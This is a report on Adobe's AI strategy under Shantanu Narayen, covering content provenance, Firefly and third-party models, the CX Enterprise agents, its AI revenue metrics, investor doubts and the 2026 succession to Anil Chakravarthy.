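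The system attaches a signed record to a file. A camera can record when it took a photograph, and Photoshop can then add that someone changed the background or used Firefly. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it together with the record. If anyone later alters the file or the record, the two no longer match, and a program that checks the signature can warn the viewer. Adobe and several other companies, including Microsoft and the BBC, formed a group in 2021 to write a technical standard for these records.

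Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and some websites strip it from uploaded pictures, so a missing record proves very little. An intact record shows who signed the file, but not whether the scene was staged. The method is better at helping honest publishers prove what they did than at catching dishonest ones. At Stanford, Narayen said that the initiative had 900 member companies, and he hoped that provenance would also help creators get paid for their work. In its letter to stockholders, Adobe (2026) reported more than 5,500 members, although a company can join without labelling any pictures.

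Narayen has also had a modest role in advising the US government on AI. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed him to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, along with Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others. The board advised on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. The department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including this one, in January 2025, when the Trump administration took office.

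### Other companies' models

In 2023, Adobe had marketed Firefly partly on how its models differed from other companies'. In March 2025, it announced that the Firefly application would also offer other companies' models. By that October, it offered more than 25, from Google, OpenAI, Runway and others, and customers could use them inside Photoshop and other Creative Cloud programs. When Google released Nano Banana, a popular image-editing model, Adobe added it to Firefly the same day.

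Narayen explained the reasoning to Hoffman by comparing AI models to operating systems. Adobe had done well by supporting Mac and Windows, and later iPhones and Android phones. He thought only four or five companies could afford to build the largest language models, and that Adobe would be crazy not to make use of their spending. In September 2025 he gave investors a new explanation for Firefly, saying Adobe had built it to understand such models well enough to fit any of them into its programs (Adobe, 2025). That understanding may well have been a benefit, but in 2023 he had emphasised the licensed data.

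The change weakens the first step of the original plan. Adobe reserves the phrase "commercially safe" for its own models because it cannot vouch in the same way for what Google or OpenAI trained theirs on. A designer may now have to choose between the model that makes the best picture and the one with Adobe's assurances. According to Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), Anil Chakravarthy said in September 2026 that Adobe would also offer "intelligent routing", in which the software picks a suitable model for the customer. A cautious business will want to know whether the model the software picked comes with Adobe's assurances.

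### AI agents and CX Enterprise

Firefly makes pictures on request, while an AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks of several steps, so it can take over some of the work between pictures. At its April 2026 conference, Adobe launched CX Enterprise, a system of agents for marketing departments. The main agent, CX Enterprise Coworker, starts from a business goal, such as winning back a retailer's customers who have stopped buying. It would then gather the relevant customer data, draw up a campaign, give parts of the job to other agents and carry out the plan. Another new product, Brand Intelligence, learns from the drafts that a company's staff approve or reject, so that the agents' work looks and sounds like the company's own.

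CX Enterprise applies Narayen's argument about the whole workflow. Chakravarthy, who ran this business, told Umoh that generating a draft was becoming easy, but turning it into something a company could trust and recognise as its own was still hard. He estimated that AI companies were moving at 100 miles an hour and their customers at 10. Adobe had to move faster than its customers without breaking the software they relied on.

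Adobe also signed up more than 30 AI industry partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Decoder's *Adobe fights AI disruption of its own business model*. These partnerships let customers use Adobe's tools from another company's AI system. By June, users could ask ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude to edit a picture, and Adobe's Creative Agent would do the editing.

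Adobe's AI partners compete with it more directly than operating system makers did. Apple and Microsoft sometimes competed with Adobe, but nobody could retouch a photograph with Windows alone. The AI partners sell models that can make and edit pictures without Adobe's software, and Anthropic released a design tool, Claude Design, just before the Adobe conference. If people begin their work in a chatbot, its owner decides how prominently Adobe appears there, but Adobe presumably thinks being absent would be worse.

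Agents also undermine per-seat pricing, under which a customer pays for each person who uses the software. If a marketing department of ten can do the same work with six people and some agents, Adobe loses four subscriptions even though its software is doing more. Narayen acknowledged in April that business models would change. In its prepared remarks that June, Adobe (2026) said it was adding prices based on how much AI customers use and on the results they get. The Creative Agent, for example, uses generative credits.

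It is too early to say how much customers will pay for any of this. Adobe reported in June that more than 80 percent of customers of its two main marketing platforms were using agent features, and that over 150 large companies had tried Coworker before its general release. Neither figure measures how often customers used the agents or how much they paid.

### How much Adobe earns from AI

Adobe publishes two measures of its AI business, both in annual recurring revenue (ARR). AI-first ARR covers only products that Adobe sells for their AI, such as the Firefly application, the Acrobat assistant that answers questions about PDFs, and some marketing tools. AI-influenced ARR, which is far larger, also includes established products to which Adobe has added AI.

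AI-first ARR was above $125 million in March 2025 and had doubled to more than $250 million by September. It passed $500 million in June 2026, including nearly $300 million from Firefly. Nordqvist reports that in September 2026 it was above $650 million, or about 2.4 percent of Adobe's total ARR of $27.5 billion. Its share of growth was much larger, with AI-first ARR rising by roughly $150 million between June and September while total ARR rose by $400 million, although some of the new Firefly customers might otherwise have bought Creative Cloud.

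Adobe's AI-influenced annual recurring revenue (ARR) was above $5 billion in September 2025. Three months later, Adobe said it exceeded a third of total ARR, which would be at least $8.4 billion. Adobe had begun to include AI-first products in the figure, but these were worth only a few hundred million dollars. Total ARR grew by about $2.6 billion in that entire fiscal year, so new sales cannot explain most of the jump. Adobe must have begun counting many existing subscriptions as AI-influenced.

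Adobe includes Creative Cloud Pro in its AI-influenced annual recurring revenue (ARR). In June 2025 it gave that name to its full creative plan in North America, added more AI and raised the monthly price from $59.99 to $69.99. Existing subscribers moved to the new plan when they renewed unless they chose a cheaper one. A designer who never uses a generative feature can therefore add about $840 a year to AI-influenced ARR. Adobe says it wants its entire business to be AI-influenced, which would make AI-influenced ARR equal to total ARR.

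Narayen's last large decision about AI as chief executive was to offer more of it for free. Adobe said in June 2026 that a growing number of visitors to its website wanted to finish one task quickly and were not ready to buy a subscription. These visitors seem similar to the people he had expected to be rare in 2023. Adobe decided to send more of them to free versions of Firefly and Acrobat, and accepted that ARR from individual subscribers would grow more slowly for the rest of the year. It had made a similar sacrifice when it moved to subscriptions, but those customers eventually had to pay if they wanted new versions of Photoshop, whereas free users can keep using the free versions without paying. By September, more than 100 million people a month were using the free versions of Adobe's creative programs, up more than 70 percent in a year. Nordqvist notes that this figure does not measure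 how many of them have become paying customers.

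## Investor doubts and the handover of 2026

Adobe charges per user for most of its software, so its income depends on how many people its customers employ to make pictures, videos and campaigns. For much of 2026, investors worried that AI would reduce that number, and Adobe's shares fell while its revenue rose. Narayen announced his departure during this period.

### How AI could hurt a company paid per seat

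Someone who wants a picture for a presentation can ask a chatbot for one instead of paying Adobe for Photoshop or a stock photograph. This has already hurt Adobe's stock image business. In Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said that standalone sales of stock images were falling faster than they had planned. Narayen put that business at about $450 million a year, less than 2 percent of Adobe's annualized recurring revenue (ARR). Without it, he said, total ARR would have grown by about 11.2 percent instead of 10.9 percent. Some of the lost customers may have moved to Adobe's own image generator, Firefly, which also competes with stock photographs.

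AI can also let a customer do the same work with fewer people, even if all of them still use Photoshop. An AI agent may also do the editing without anyone opening the program, and Adobe can charge for that work only if the agent uses Adobe's tools.

A hypothetical marketing department has 100 designers, each on a plan that costs $840 a year, roughly the price of the full Creative Cloud, so Adobe receives $84,000 a year. The department then finds that 70 designers with AI can do the work of 100, and it cancels 30 seats worth $25,200. If each remaining designer buys $120 of extra generative credits a year, Adobe recovers $8,400 and ends up with $67,200, a fifth less than before. If each buys $360 of credits, Adobe's revenue returns to $84,000, and it rises above that if they buy more.

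The break-even amount is the seat price times the share of seats cut, divided by the share that remains. It rises much faster than the cuts do.

| Seats cut | AI spending per remaining designer that keeps Adobe's revenue level |
|---|---|
| 10% | $93 |
| 30% | $360 |
| 50% | $840 |
| 70% | $1,960 |

Profit is harder to replace than revenue, because generating pictures uses a lot of computing power. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, Adobe spent about 9 cents to deliver each dollar of subscription revenue. If it spent 50 cents to deliver each dollar of credits, the 70 designers would each have to buy about $655 of credits, not $360, to replace the profit from the 30 lost seats.

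Adobe does best if the department keeps all its designers and has them make more. With 100 designers each buying $120 of credits, Adobe would receive $96,000. The company expects something like this. Kerravala reports that Adobe predicted at its April conference that demand for content would grow fivefold in two years. That growth would help Adobe only if people or agents using its software did the extra work.

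### Record revenue and a falling share price

In March 2026 Adobe reported record first-quarter revenue of $6.40 billion, up 12 percent from a year earlier, but its shares had fallen about 23 percent since January. Fortune (2026) described a wider sell-off of software shares in February. The Information (2026) reported that companies such as Figma and HubSpot had begun to mention competition from AI agents in their securities filings, although their chief executives played down the threat.

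Revenue then rose to $6.62 billion in the second quarter and $6.76 billion in the third, which Adobe (2026) again called record results. The shares kept falling. According to *The Adobe Stock Debate Is About to Get Interesting* (Jadeja, 2026), they traded at $239.94 on 2 October, down 31 percent for the year. With roughly 395 million shares, Adobe was worth about $95 billion, or nine times the profit analysts expected over the coming year. Jadeja points out that this was half the multiple investors paid for Autodesk, which makes design software for engineers and architects, and that Adobe was growing faster than Salesforce.

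A price that low implies that investors expect profits to shrink, though profits have not shrunk so far. The investment newsletter longyield found no sign of disruption in the second-quarter accounts, but added that this was exactly the pessimists' point, because disruption never shows until it arrives.

Investors' doubts deserve to be taken seriously because Adobe's revenue could be hiding a slowdown in 2026. Revenue still reflects contracts that customers signed months earlier, while ARR shows sooner what they are signing now. When Adobe gave up perpetual licences, for example, ARR rose while revenue was still falling. In the third quarter of 2026, Adobe added 36 percent less ARR, after cancellations, than a year earlier. Growth in contracted revenue that Adobe had not yet earned also slowed, from 13 percent in the first quarter to 8 percent in the third.

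Adobe's growth target also became easier to meet. In March, the company expected total ARR to grow 10.2 percent in fiscal 2026, not counting Semrush, which it was about to buy. In its second-quarter results, Adobe (2026) kept the target at 10.2 percent but included Semrush's $480 million, which is nearly two percentage points of growth. This in effect lowered the target for the rest of the company to a little over 8 percent.

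Earnings per share rose 8 percent in the second quarter, but net income rose only 1 percent, partly because of one-off charges. Most of the difference arose because Adobe bought back its own shares, leaving about 6 percent fewer to divide the profit among.

### "The bears have it all wrong"

Narayen told CNBC in April that "the bears have it all wrong", though he granted that business models would change. According to MarketBeat, one example he gave that month was companies paying for the capacity to produce marketing content automatically, which need not cost them less when they employ fewer designers.

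Narayen said ARR was weaker because Adobe had chosen to steer more visitors to free versions of its programs. He called the result a "phase shift", meaning that the money would arrive later. Adobe had done this before, giving away Acrobat Reader for years so that PDF would spread and businesses would buy Acrobat. In March he said he expected products sold mainly for their AI to become Adobe's "next billion dollar business".

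He also thought investors misunderstood the companies that make AI models. On the March call he predicted that only two or three very large language models would succeed and that small model companies would struggle to survive, because people want a way of working and not just a model. He expected the survivors to need Adobe's customers as much as Adobe needed their technology. This is plausible for a company like Google, which gains users when Adobe offers its image model, but it is less reassuring if one of the survivors also builds editing tools.

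Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, asked on the same call why Adobe was confident that free users would pay. Dan Durn, then the finance chief, answered that some already did and that Acrobat had shown the method worked. But ARR would also slow if customers were leaving for competitors. To tell the two causes apart, investors would need to know how many free users became subscribers and how long they stayed.

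Later events favoured the sceptics a little. In March David Wadhwani, the head of the creative business, told analysts to expect growth to accelerate in the second half of the year. In June Adobe lowered its second-half expectations for individual subscribers and postponed planned changes to the Creative Cloud range. Narayen said that customers' behaviour was changing at "an unprecedented speed", according to a transcript of the *Q2 FY2026 Adobe Earnings Conference Call* (2026). S&P Global's review of the call (2026) noted that Adobe was putting new users ahead of near-term pricing.

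On the same day, Adobe announced that Durn was leaving for a job outside the software industry. The shares had already fallen more than 6 percent that day and dropped more than 5 percent further in late trading. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the late fall to Durn's departure, but the lower ARR expectations were surely also a reason to sell.

Jadeja's outlet still rated the shares a buy in October, with a target of $286.62 from its pricing model. The model's pessimistic case, $249.08, was above the share price at the time, so it cannot have allowed for anything like the outcome the bears feared. The bears may still be wrong, because Adobe was highly profitable, with double-digit revenue growth and plenty of money to spend on new products. SmartArena's *Výsledky Adobe za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026* lists Adobe's next results for 9 December.

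### The memo of 12 March

Just before the March earnings call, Narayen announced that he would step down as chief executive. In *Shantanu Narayen Message to Adobe Employees* (2026), he wrote that he had told the board he would leave the role once it found a successor. He would stay on as chair to support the next chief executive, as he said Warnock and Geschke had done for him. "This is not a goodbye by any means but a time for reflection," he added.

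He wrote that Adobe had grown from about 3,000 employees to more than 30,000, and from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $25 billion. These figures start in 1998, when he joined, and so include a decade in which other people were chief executive. When he took over at the end of 2007, Adobe had about 7,000 employees and annual revenue of $3.16 billion. Its workforce therefore grew more than fourfold during his 19 years in charge, and its revenue more than eightfold, to the $26.6 billion it expected for fiscal 2026. (No full year had reached $25 billion when he wrote the memo.)

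That is revenue growth of about 12 percent a year, compared with about 13 percent in the ten years before Narayen became chief executive. But such a rate is harder to sustain in a company several times the size, and he had also run much of the business in those earlier years.

The market's first reaction was mild, with the shares slipping 1.43 percent in after-hours trading, according to Fortune. The memo's effect cannot be separated from that of the results, which beat analysts' forecasts but also contained the bad news about stock images. Futurum Group's *Adobe Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show AI Monetization Progress Amid CEO Transition* said the announcement added uncertainty when investors were already waiting for new ARR to pick up.

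### Choosing Chakravarthy

On the day of the memo, Adobe (2026) announced that the search committee under Frank Calderoni, the lead independent director, would consider candidates from inside and outside the company. When an analyst asked what the board wanted, Narayen said Adobe would always be "a product company" at its core and that its next leader should see where AI was taking creative work and marketing. He expected the search to last a few months. In June he said he hoped the new chief executive would be in place in time to shape the plans for fiscal 2027.

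On 3 September, just under six months after the memo, the board unanimously chose Anil Chakravarthy. He had studied computer science in Varanasi, in northern India, and had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After jobs at McKinsey, VeriSign and Symantec, he joined Informatica, a data-management company, in 2013 and spent four years as its chief executive. He came to Adobe in January 2020 to run the customer experience business and took charge of sales to large companies that September.

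Stan (2026), in *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner*, stressed that Chakravarthy had never run Creative Cloud. Wadhwani, who had, was the obvious internal alternative, though Adobe did not name the other candidates. Chakravarthy did have some familiarity with the creative programs, because his sales staff had been selling them to businesses for six years.

The choice may mean the board expects more of Adobe's growth to come from large companies than from individual designers. Executives described business customers as a strength throughout 2026, while the lower expectations in June concerned individual subscribers. Large companies are also the most likely to accept a price based on results, since they negotiate their contracts and can measure what a campaign earns. In longform.social's *The top priority for Adobe’s next CEO* (2026), the analyst Gerry Murray had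 argued in April that Adobe must become the system connecting its customers' content, data and sales, which closely describes the business Chakravarthy already ran.

A simpler explanation is that he had been a chief executive before. Either way, he will have to convince creative professionals who already suspected Adobe of caring more about scale than craft. Umoh had reported in the spring that people inside Adobe were asking whether its future depended more on its creative roots or on selling to large businesses. Steve Day, the interim finance chief who replaced Durn, had been at Adobe for 20 years and also came from the customer experience side.

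Adobe's shares fell about 18 percent in the month to 2 October, which included Chakravarthy's appointment and the third-quarter results. Jadeja reports that small investors turned pessimistic after OpenAI released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the fall is weak evidence of what they thought of Chakravarthy.

### What Narayen keeps

The board set the handover for 1 December 2026, exactly 19 years after Narayen took over from Chizen. Chakravarthy was also to join the board.

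In March Narayen planned to remain as chair, but by September he was to take the larger role of executive chair. Adobe said he would work closely with Chakravarthy on the transition and support the company's "ongoing transformation", but it set no end date and did not list his powers. Chizen had kept a much smaller role for only a year in 2007.

Chakravarthy can consult Narayen, who knows every part of Adobe, but the arrangement could also make some decisions awkward. If the free versions bring in too few subscribers, Chakravarthy may want to reverse a policy that Narayen introduced in his last months as chief executive, while Narayen chairs the board that judges him. Calderoni's role as lead independent director therefore still matters, even though Adobe has separated the posts of chair and chief executive.

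### Why he left

Narayen gave no specific reason for leaving when he did. He told analysts that there "never would have been a good time", and that he wanted to be open about his decision and let the board choose his successor. He was 62 and had been chief executive for more than 18 years, so a planned departure needs no special explanation. The board kept him in the job until it had a replacement and then gave him a larger role than he had first announced, which suggests that the directors had not lost confidence in him.

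Fortune connected Narayen's departure with pressure to deliver on AI, and the timing makes this plausible. The shares had fallen sharply, and he announced his exit on the day Adobe reported that free products were holding back ARR. He also announced it without a successor, whereas in 2007 Adobe named Chizen's replacement on the day it announced Chizen's departure, as one would expect of a fully planned succession.

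A stock grant to Narayen, reported less than two months before the memo, is weak evidence that the board had expected him to stay. Companies use such grants to keep executives, but they also give them every year as ordinary pay, and he was going to remain at Adobe anyway. The analysts' praise on the March call is also weak evidence that he left by choice, since people rarely ask during a farewell whether someone was forced out. Several analysts congratulated him warmly, and Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley called his stewardship "legendary".

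On balance, the evidence suggests that Narayen left voluntarily, though the demands of AI may have hastened his departure. At 62, he could have decided, without any director asking him to leave, that the next change of business model would take a decade and that someone else should lead it. Neither the memo nor the grant can show whether he would have stayed longer if the shares had been rising.
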